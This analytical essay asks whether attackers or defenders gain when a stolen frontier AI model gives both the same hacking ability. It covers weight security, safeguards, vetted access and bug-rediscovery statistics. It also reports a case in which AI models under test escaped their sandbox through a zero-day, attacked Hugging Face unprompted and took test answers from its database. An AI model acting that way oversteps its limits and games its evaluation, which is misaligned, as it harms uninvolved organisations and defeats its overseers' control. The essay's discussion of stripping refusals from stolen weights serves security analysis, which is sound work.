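# Attackers and defenders with the same AI model: who has the edge after a frontier model is stolen

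## What happens when a frontier model is stolen, and why parity matters

A frontier AI model matches or beats the most capable models of its day. The frontier models of 2026 can find flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them, and the makers of that software use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. If someone stole such a model, attackers and defenders would have the same tool. Which side had the advantage would then depend on how much computing power each can buy, how many skilled people each employs, who can read the source code, how long the defenders had the model to themselves, and whether they have since switched to a better one.

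The thief is whoever holds the stolen copy and attacks with it, most plausibly a state. The copy has none of the updates the developer makes after the theft. A defender is anyone who uses the developer's model to protect software or networks, from a browser maker to the staff who run a hospital's computers.

### What the thief takes

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The first layer transforms the input text, and each later layer transforms the previous layer's result until an answer comes out (Rescorla 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). To train the model, the developer starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model's predictions improve. The trained weights are stored in a file, terabytes in size, and anyone who has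 the file can run the model without the developer.

Training a model costs far more than running it. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan by which the weights fit together. It contains far less information than the weights, so an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the stolen file. Running a trained model is called inference, and RAND put its cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that rate a billion tokens cost under $5,000, and GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion. Prices differ for newer models,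 which also need specialised hardware that a thief has to own or rent. Still, a state that could never have trained the model may well be able to run it.

Someone who steals a model file also gets the model's hacking ability. Developers limit what their customers can do by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking who holds an account, but these safeguards don't remove the underlying skill. The AI company Anthropic showed this when it released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it.

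The developer's filters, monitoring and account checks run on its own servers, so they do not apply to a thief who runs the weights on private machines. Refusals trained into the model remain in the stolen weights, but the thief can fine-tune the model further, which Rescorla notes is inexpensive compared with the original training. He likewise concludes that the guardrails providers put around hosted models do not restrict people who run their own copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

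### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the working code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. A flaw that is successfully repaired goes through five stages, and attackers and defenders have different opportunities at each.

1. **Found.** Either side may get there first. If the thief does and keeps quiet, the flaw is a zero-day, one that the software's maker does not yet know about, and the thief can use it until somebody else finds it. RAND gives cases of attackers who held zero-days for years before anyone reported them.
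2. **Reported.** A defender tells the maker. This protects nobody yet, and a thief who already has the flaw can carry on.
3. **Fixed.** The maker writes and tests a patch. Some flaws are hard to close completely, and RAND treats the reported but only partly patched ones as a separate opportunity for attackers.
4. **Fix published.** Users can now protect themselves. The thief can also read the patch and work out what it repairs.
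5. **Fix installed.** Protection begins here, one machine at a time. The wait between publication and installation is the patch gap.

The last stage can take years. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012, and they had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. The breach at the password manager LastPass started in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch was released. Attackers reportedly used Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems stayed vulnerable long after a patch was available. All three examples come from RAND's study and predate AI models that could hack.

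Meanwhile, the thief's work is getting faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours when the essay was written.

A thief can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to get it through four more stages, most of which depend on other people. But the defender has one large advantage in return, because an installed fix stops every attacker from using that flaw, including those nobody has detected. A fix can also ruin a zero-day that took the thief months of work.

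Software flaws are also only part of hacking. RAND lists 38 ways someone might steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI-written exploits get too much attention, and that the greater risk is attackers working faster and more widely at every step of an operation. A stolen model would also help with the steps that don't exploit software flaws, and patching software doesn't stop attackers from bribing employees.

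### How exposed the weights are

RAND's study defines five levels of security for model weights by the attackers each can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 4 against most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach it. The levels rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

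On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

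The objection is fair against the exact rating but weaker against the conclusion, most of which Anthropic had already conceded. In a risk report that August, as Faisal recounts, the company said its security for its more capable models was insufficient and called state attackers with novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also placed the leading companies at roughly level 3.

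The gap is also unlikely to close quickly. Mehta's summary of the same Financial Times story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), gives Rosen's remedies as isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models, which companies in a race want to avoid. The companies are, however, recruiting former intelligence staff, as Constantin (2026) describes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

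In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. These cases show that weights can leak, but they are otherwise a poor match for the scenario because a model leaked onto the internet is available to defenders as well as attackers, while a state that stole one for hacking would keep it to itself.

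Later incidents have come close to model theft in other ways. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. A developer can end stolen access by cancelling a key, which doesn't work once the weights are stolen.

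Copying a model is different from stealing it. A rival can train a new model to imitate an existing one's answers, but the new model has its own weights and may not have the original's strengths. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models. A state can also hack with AI without having stolen a model. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several government agencies, according to a New York Times report cited in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

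None of these incidents is a publicly confirmed theft of a current frontier model's weights by a state. That may offer little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Why equal models are the case to study

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. Suppose an attacker spends a million dollars on finding and using vulnerabilities. The balance favours offence if defenders must spend ten million to prevent the damage, and defence if they need only a hundred thousand. A new technology shifts the balance when it cuts one side's costs by more than the other's.

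RAND warns against estimating the cost of an attack as though the attacker started from nothing, for instance by asking what it costs to buy or develop one exploit for the Chrome browser. A state that already has the staff and tools pays only for the next operation. Similarly, the developer of a stolen model has already paid for its training, and the thief pays for the theft only once. After that, each search for flaws takes computing power and labour, as it does for a defender.

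Parity, the condition in which both sides have a model of the same quality, helps show how much a side's circumstances matter. In most real comparisons the models are unequal, so it is hard to tell whether a side did well because of its model or its circumstances. Mozilla, for example, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Rescorla points out that Mozilla had early access to the model, and he does not count this apparent success for defenders as evidence against his view that attackers will often get to the flaws first. When the models are equally good, differences in money, people, access and time have to explain the result.

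The two remaining questions are who gains when the models are equal, and whether defenders stay ahead of a stolen copy that the developer no longer updates. The second question arises because parity begins to decline on the day of the theft, as the developer trains a better model while the thief still has the old one.

Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time, because they have similar tools to defenders, will probably find the same flaws, and can strike before patches are installed. Holley, whose account of the Firefox work Rescorla cites, argues that a program has a finite number of defects, so defenders with good enough tools will eventually remove them. Rescorla grants that this may happen. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long the period before then will last and how much harm it will do, which depends on how fast fixes reach machines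 and how many new flaws arrive with new code.

### Evidence from stand-ins

There is no public case to examine, so the evidence for what a thief could do is mostly indirect. Defenders' use of frontier models is better documented, because restricted early-access programmes provide direct evidence of how many flaws defenders find and what happens to those flaws afterwards. One example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners Mythos Preview before any general release. Such programmes cannot show how an opponent with the same model would have responded.

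The nearest substitute for the thief's copy is an open-weight model. The two are alike in the ways that matter most for misuse: the user runs the model on private hardware, the original developer cannot monitor it or switch it off, and the provider's filters do not apply. Rescorla cites work showing that open-weight models can already find and exploit vulnerabilities much as closed ones do.

Open-weight models are a misleading substitute for a stolen model in two opposite ways. The best open-weight models have historically trailed the best closed ones by six months to a year, although some measurements put recent Chinese releases level on certain tasks. Defenders have therefore usually had months with a comparable model before an open-weight one reaches the same level of skill. A theft soon after training could cut that to weeks or nothing, so the open-weight record probably understates the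 danger from an early theft. But an open-weight release gives every criminal group access at once, whereas a state with a secret copy is a single attacker with reason to use it sparingly and keep the theft hidden, so attack volumes after an open release may overstate what one thief would do.

Open-weight models also have different weights from the models that defenders use. If an attacker's open-weight model misses a flaw that a defender's closed model found, the difference between the models may be the cause, so the result does not show whether two parties running identical weights would find the same flaws.

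## Why identical weights do not make identical tools

On the day of the theft, the thief's copy of the weights is identical to the developer's. But the developer's copy runs inside a working service, with chips, software and engineers to support it, while the thief has only a file. Most of the service's safeguards don't come with that file. The thief therefore starts with less equipment than the defenders but fewer restrictions, and can buy or build most of the missing equipment.

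### What the thief has to rebuild

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee writes that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it, and that anyone able to steal them has probably taken many of the company's other secrets too. Getting only the weights is therefore the worst case for a thief, who would still need chips, software to serve the model, and a harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions).

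A model answers quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's B300, a leading AI chip, has 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 terabytes. A two-terabyte model would nearly fill one such server, and a bigger model would need several linked together. Each server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is little to a state, and a state with an AI industry already has many. A state without them could rent some, but it would be running the stolen model on someone else's machines. One or a few servers are enough to start hacking, but how much hacking the thief can do at once depends on its total compute, and a gap in compute could last for years.

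Serving software loads the weights, divides them among the chips and handles many requests together. Free programs such as vLLM do this for open-weight models, and the thief's engineers would have to adapt one to the stolen architecture. Developers tune their own serving software to get more text out of each chip, so the thief would probably pay more at first to generate the same amount of text. A capable team might need weeks to build a basic version and months to build an efficient one. These times are guesses, since no state has publicly done this. Countries whose companies build large models already have engineers with the right experience, though.

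The harness lets the model run commands, read the results, keep notes and try again, and its settings can change what the same weights achieve. In the ExploitBench test, a model has to turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on this test with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol with extra security training. Sol did better when the harness allowed 300 turns, or rounds of acting and reading the result. At 600 turns the gap narrowed, although neither model's weights had changed.

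Defenders' harnesses do much that a thief doesn't need. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, a suite of security products, keeps an inventory of a customer's code, looks for flaws, confirms them, finds the person responsible and checks that the fix works. A thief can skip the steps after confirmation. The thief also needs ways to disguise where attacks come from, but a state hacking group already has those.

### Safeguards that bind only defenders

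Someone who steals a model's weights also gets the refusals trained into them, but not the filters the developer runs outside the model. OpenAI's published figures show how much each of these blocks when its models are asked to do advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards on and 2.0% without the outside filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

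In this test, nearly all the blocking came from the weights themselves. A thief who stole Sol would gain only half a percentage point until they removed the refusals through further training, as Banerjee expects a thief to do. The skill seems to survive such training, because OpenAI's cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. A thief who stole GPT-5.6-Cyber would find most of that training already done, which makes the models that developers build for defenders especially attractive to steal.

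These figures exaggerate the burden on ordinary defenders. OpenAI chose requests from the more dangerous kinds of security work, and Sol without its filters may refuse other requests far less often. Under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can use the company's general models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Defenders have more trouble when they must handle live attack code or prove that a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

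### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agent used a rigged dataset to make one of the company's servers run the attacker's code. It collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the defenders did next.

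Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Its security team then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events which credentials the attacker had touched, and which activity was real and which a decoy. The team first sent the material to frontier models hosted by their developers. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

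Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off its production filters. The models found a zero-day in the software separating them from the internet and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and took them from its production database. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names an internal research prototype, never meant for release, as the main driver.

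OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact, but it does not mention the refusals. Hugging Face is the first-hand source for those, and it did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has some interest in how the episode is interpreted, although it also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

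This is about the closest public example of the asymmetry that a theft would create. The attacker ran a frontier model with its safeguards reduced, while the defenders could not get full use of any frontier model. The refusals seem to have done little damage, because an open-weight model could do the job and Hugging Face had people who knew how to run one. A hospital might not have the staff or the machines. Commenters on the disclosure disagreed about what hardware such an investigation needs. One wondered whether it required a server with eight B300s, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough.

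The incident also suggests that a thief could manage with a fairly plain harness. OpenAI's models were working in a harness built for a test when they broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. But they used a lot of computing power to get out, and the prototype was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Vetted access

Developers have tried to lift the burden by offering models with fewer refusals to defenders whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its scheme after the attack. The main tiers, as they stood around the start of December 2026, were these:

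| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Fewer refusals for code review, malware analysis and incident response, but not on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Attack testing and vulnerability research, fewer refusals on the newest models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
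| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

Google's similar scheme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

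The higher tiers are hard to qualify for. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a small testing firm must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and show proof of recent client work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It also weighs whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against giving access to another attacker, but they will exclude some genuine defenders because of where they work or whom they work for.

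Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made the Red Team wait longer. The agent at Hugging Face spread through the company's clusters in a weekend. A defender who applies during such an attack will probably get an answer too late, so the schemes mostly help defenders who have already joined.

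Even approved defenders may not get the best model. Under OpenAI's rules, Daybreak Blue members still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so they have to choose between a newer model and one that refuses fewer requests. The strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, went at first to a handful of customers. By Shao's account, researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers.

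Neither company's published rules give the number of approved defenders, so outsiders can't tell how many lack access. The number must be large, because OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to operate such models. OpenAI hopes to reach them through security firms, and has since let companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its cyber models into their products. It has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others. Anthropic allows approved firms to do security work for clients, but doesn't yet allow products that let clients instruct the model. These arrangements could protect many organisations that would never pass the checks themselves, if they can afford a security firm or receive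 a subsidy.

### Narrow or broad access

In April 2026 Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use its Mythos Preview model because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI was meanwhile adding access tiers to let in more defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. OpenAI argued in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* that attackers would not wait and similar skills would spread anyway, so trusted defenders should have them first, with stricter checks for stronger models. After the Hugging Face incident, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further, saying in posts that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes that he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do.

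Sacks is persuasive about a task like reading an attack log, where the refusals slowed the defenders and an attacker could have used GLM-5.2 too. The argument is weaker for work that only the strongest models can do, because refusals there still withhold help from attackers who have no equivalent model. The companies' policies have also moved closer together than their April statements suggest. Anthropic now accepts individual researchers, while OpenAI started GPT-6 Cyber with a very small group.

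A theft would weaken the case for narrow access, which is that it keeps a dangerous capability away from attackers. Restricting defenders' access would no longer keep the capability from the state that stole the weights, though it would still keep it from criminals and other states. A developer that knew of the theft would therefore have good reason to approve more defenders, and to approve them faster. If the thief kept the theft secret, the developer wouldn't know it had this reason.

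### How long each difference lasts

The thief has to adapt the serving software, build a harness and remove the refusals only once. A state with its own AI industry could probably finish this work within months, and possibly much sooner. The defenders' problem with safeguards comes back with each new release, as Daybreak Blue shows. Approval solves it for defenders who get it. For everyone else, it will last as long as developers sell powerful models to the public, because a provider that doesn't know who is asking has to judge by the request, and an investigator's request can look just like an attacker's.

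Defenders can also lose a hosted model overnight. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions later that month. *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, an essay by former Hugging Face employee fdaudens, mentions the episode. Nobody can suspend a stolen copy. Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, which is a sensible precaution, but that model will usually be weaker than the stolen one.

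Keeping the model under control is the thief's one lasting problem that money doesn't easily solve. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set. A thief who strips the refusals out of a stolen model may get an agent more like the one that broke into Hugging Face, which chose its own target and was noisy enough for security teams at both companies to notice. A state that wants to keep its theft secret would have to watch such an agent closely, and would lose some of the speed that made the model worth stealing.

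## Whether both sides find the same vulnerabilities

An installed fix stops every attacker from exploiting the flaw it repairs, so the value of a stolen model depends heavily on how many of the same flaws attackers and defenders find.

The traditional view is that independent searches for bugs barely overlap, and that this favours attackers. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues for this view with an imaginary contest over Windows 2000. Suppose the system has a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find it. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug in the first year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year, ten thousand times as much as Paddy. Anderson says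 Brian would find 100,000 bugs in the first year, with only a 10% chance that they include Paddy's. Those two figures look like a slip, because Anderson's own inputs give 10,000 bugs and 1%, which makes his case stronger.

Anderson considered three ways that Brian, the defender, might overcome his disadvantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy, the attacker, needs just a hundred helpers, or other attackers to trade with. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a large group of bugs at once. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but Anderson thought this unlikely because it would make applications harder to write.

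### What a shared model changes

In Anderson's example, every bug is equally hard to find, and even Brian, the defender, finds only a small part of the total. An AI search can differ on both counts, because a model finds some bugs repeatedly and others almost never, and it is cheap enough to run many times over the same code. If both sides use the same model, bugs that are easy for the thief to find are also easy for the defender.

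Call one attempt by the model to find flaws in a program a run, and let pᵢ be the chance that a run finds vulnerability i. A run misses that vulnerability with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the defender's D runs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^D. The thief makes A runs and finds it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^A. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the thief has the flaw and the defender doesn't. Adding this up over every flaw gives the number of exclusive finds the thief can expect:

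Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^D × [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^A]

The same pᵢ appears in both factors because both sides run the same weights. If pᵢ is above zero for the thief, it is also above zero for the defender, so the stolen model can't find any class of bug that the defender's model can't. A defender who misses a bug that the thief's copy found was unlucky or searched too little.

In an example with invented numbers, a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 600 are easy to find, 300 are medium and 100 are hard. A run has a 10% chance of finding each easy flaw, a 1% chance for each medium one and a 0.1% chance for each hard one.

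| Thief's runs | Defender's runs | Easy | Medium | Hard | Thief's exclusive finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 600 | 190 | 10 | about 800 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 9 | 7 | about 16 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 15 | 47 | about 62 |

The defender's 300 runs remove 98% of the flaws the thief would otherwise have had, including nearly all the easy ones. A thief who then makes ten times as many runs finds less than four times as many flaws that the defender missed, and most of those are hard ones. But a thief may need only one good flaw, so Anderson's problem is smaller but remains. The defender would need about 2,250 runs to bring the expected number of missed flaws the thief finds below one, even if the thief makes only 100 runs.

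The calculation assumes that defenders immediately fix every flaw they find, which they don't. If they fixed 90% of them, the thief in the second row would have about 95 usable flaws instead of 16, most of which the defender would already know about. Real fixing rates can be much lower. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), which describes Anthropic's first month of testing, reports that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

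It also assumes that runs are independent. A defender's runs usually share a prompt and a harness, and if these lead the model away from some part of the code, all 300 runs may miss the same bug. A thief can also deliberately search where defenders don't. Attackers already did this with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that they concentrated on code they knew defenders weren't fuzzing. He still expects two parties who review the same code with the same AI model to find mostly the same bugs, though he offers this as an intuition.

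Some evidence suggests that a different harness wouldn't much change what the thief finds. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, replaced a bare prompt with a detailed one and a map of how the code's functions connect. The number of security bugs found, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for a small open-weight model but by only 2% for the frontier model GPT-5.5, which is within the normal variation between runs. Their results on part of CyberGym, a test built from known flaws in open-source software, pointed the same way. However, a model could find the same number of bugs with two harnesses without finding the same ones.

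If the thief is a state, it also has human hackers and can run open-weight models alongside the stolen one. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's main experiment, 14.3% of the 265 confirmed security flaws turned up with only one of the models tested. A defender who relies on a single developer's model could therefore miss bugs that the thief finds with another. Defenders can address this by using several models too.

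### Duplicate reports on the Linux kernel

Since early 2026, many strangers have been searching the Linux kernel's code with similar models, and its maintainers receive security reports on a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the reports, said in an April comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the list was receiving five to ten a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. He said that most were correct and that duplicates now arrived every day, which had never happened before. At least one duplicate among five to ten daily reports implies a duplicate rate of 10% or more.

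Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that by May, as many as three reports of the same issue were arriving within two days. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), saw different groups report the same issue in the few days it took to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (quoted in Linux Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*).

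Torvalds wanted a rule that any security bug found by AI counts as public, arguing that a bug anyone can find with standard tools is not secret. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true". He knew from using such tools that a person's interaction with the tool affects what it finds, and that luck matters even more. He still drafted the rule for the kernel's documentation, and Kroah-Hartman approved it. Anyone who finds a bug with AI help must now treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day.

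In a May debate on an open-source security mailing list, a poster signing as ROI AI, from what appears to be a company's sales address, reported seeing little evidence that duplicates are common. The poster had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the people who process the reports are better placed to know, and that many projects now discard AI-written reports without answering. A dozen reports is also a very small sample. If one report in ten were a duplicate, a batch of twelve would still contain none 28% of the time.

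ROI AI made a better point, that duplicates help in deciding what to fix first. Bachmeyer partly agreed, since a bug that two people have found is probably easy to find. A defender with the developer's model can get the same signal without waiting for anyone else's report, by running the model many times and counting how often it finds each bug. The bugs it finds repeatedly are the ones that a thief with the same weights has most likely found too.

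Still, Torvalds was talking about more or less standard AI tools, and he left out "nation-state level efforts". That exception covers a state with a stolen frontier model and a lot of computing power. Duplicates also come mostly from easy bugs, while a hard bug that one party finds and keeps secret never appears on the list. The kernel's experience is good evidence that defenders would soon learn about a thief's easy finds, but it is weak evidence about the hard ones.

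### How often one model repeats itself

Experiments with repeated runs give a better estimate of the overlap. Galea Curmi and Wilde searched a production codebase twice with each of 24 combinations of model and supporting software. The flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised them from published reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde divided the number of bugs found in both runs by the number found in either, and got between 0.35 and 0.83, depending on the model. If the two runs find about the same number of bugs, the second finds roughly half to nine-tenths of the bugs the first found. By contrast, two testers with Paddy's hours in Anderson's contest would almost never find the same bug.

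*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how much flaws vary in difficulty. The researchers work at AISLE, and they used 95 publicly known flaws that the company's AI system had found in open-source software. They gave ten small models the files containing the flaws, without describing the flaws, and ran each model four times. On average, a single run found 68% of the flaws that the same model found across all four. When the models were also given some background on the code, every model found the same 21 flaws at least once, and no model found 11 others.

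Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common in websites. Nine of the 11 that no model found were in C, which is used for much of the software that websites run on, such as encryption libraries. The flaws that only a thief finds might therefore be mostly in C code, which would be worse for defenders because so many other programs depend on it. None of the ten models was a frontier model, and a frontier model would presumably find more of the C flaws for both the thief and the defender.

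The results also support using more than one model. Four passes by the best single model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading models together found 68 on average.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small JavaScript programs that language models scanned five times each. When a model found a bug that Snyk's conventional scanner had already flagged, it found that bug in all five scans 85% of the time. About half of the models' other findings appeared in only one scan. Some of those may have been false alarms, but the overall pattern is the one the formula requires, with some findings recurring reliably and others appearing only occasionally.

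Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had to work around the stable core when he searched the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that his script went through the source files one at a time and told Claude to look at each one, because otherwise Claude would have kept finding the same vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues also gave each Mythos Preview agent a different file so that the agents wouldn't find one bug hundreds of times.

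Either side can steer its model like this. A thief could direct the stolen model to files that defenders have probably neglected, but a defender who works through every file leaves few of those. Steering should therefore help the thief most with large programs that defenders have only partly searched.

In the same tests, Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the most serious flaw turned up in a single run. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding it, a second party making a thousand runs would miss it 37% of the time. This estimate is rough because the runs looked at different files, but it suggests that one side could easily be the only one to know about a bug this hard to find, even if both use the same model equally.

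Different models find fewer of the same vulnerabilities than copies of one model do. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. The sample is very small, and part of the gap may come from how long and how cleverly Anthropic searched. Even so, attackers with open-weight models would probably find fewer of the vulnerabilities that defenders find than a thief with the stolen model would.

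### How often people found the same bugs

Collisions were much rarer before AI tools. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, with Firefox at 14%. The paper cites an earlier count by Andy Ozment, which found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins.

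RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) uses data from the attackers' side, covering 207 exploits from a private research group that served as a proxy for a state. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years of data. A zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public.

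The security writer Hanno Böck objected that RAND could not have known how many of these bugs other private groups had also found. He is right that this makes 5.7% a poor estimate of how often anybody rediscovers a bug. But public rediscovery, which RAND did measure, is more useful here, because a thief loses a zero-day when defenders find and fix it, and nobody is protected when another attacker secretly finds the same bug.

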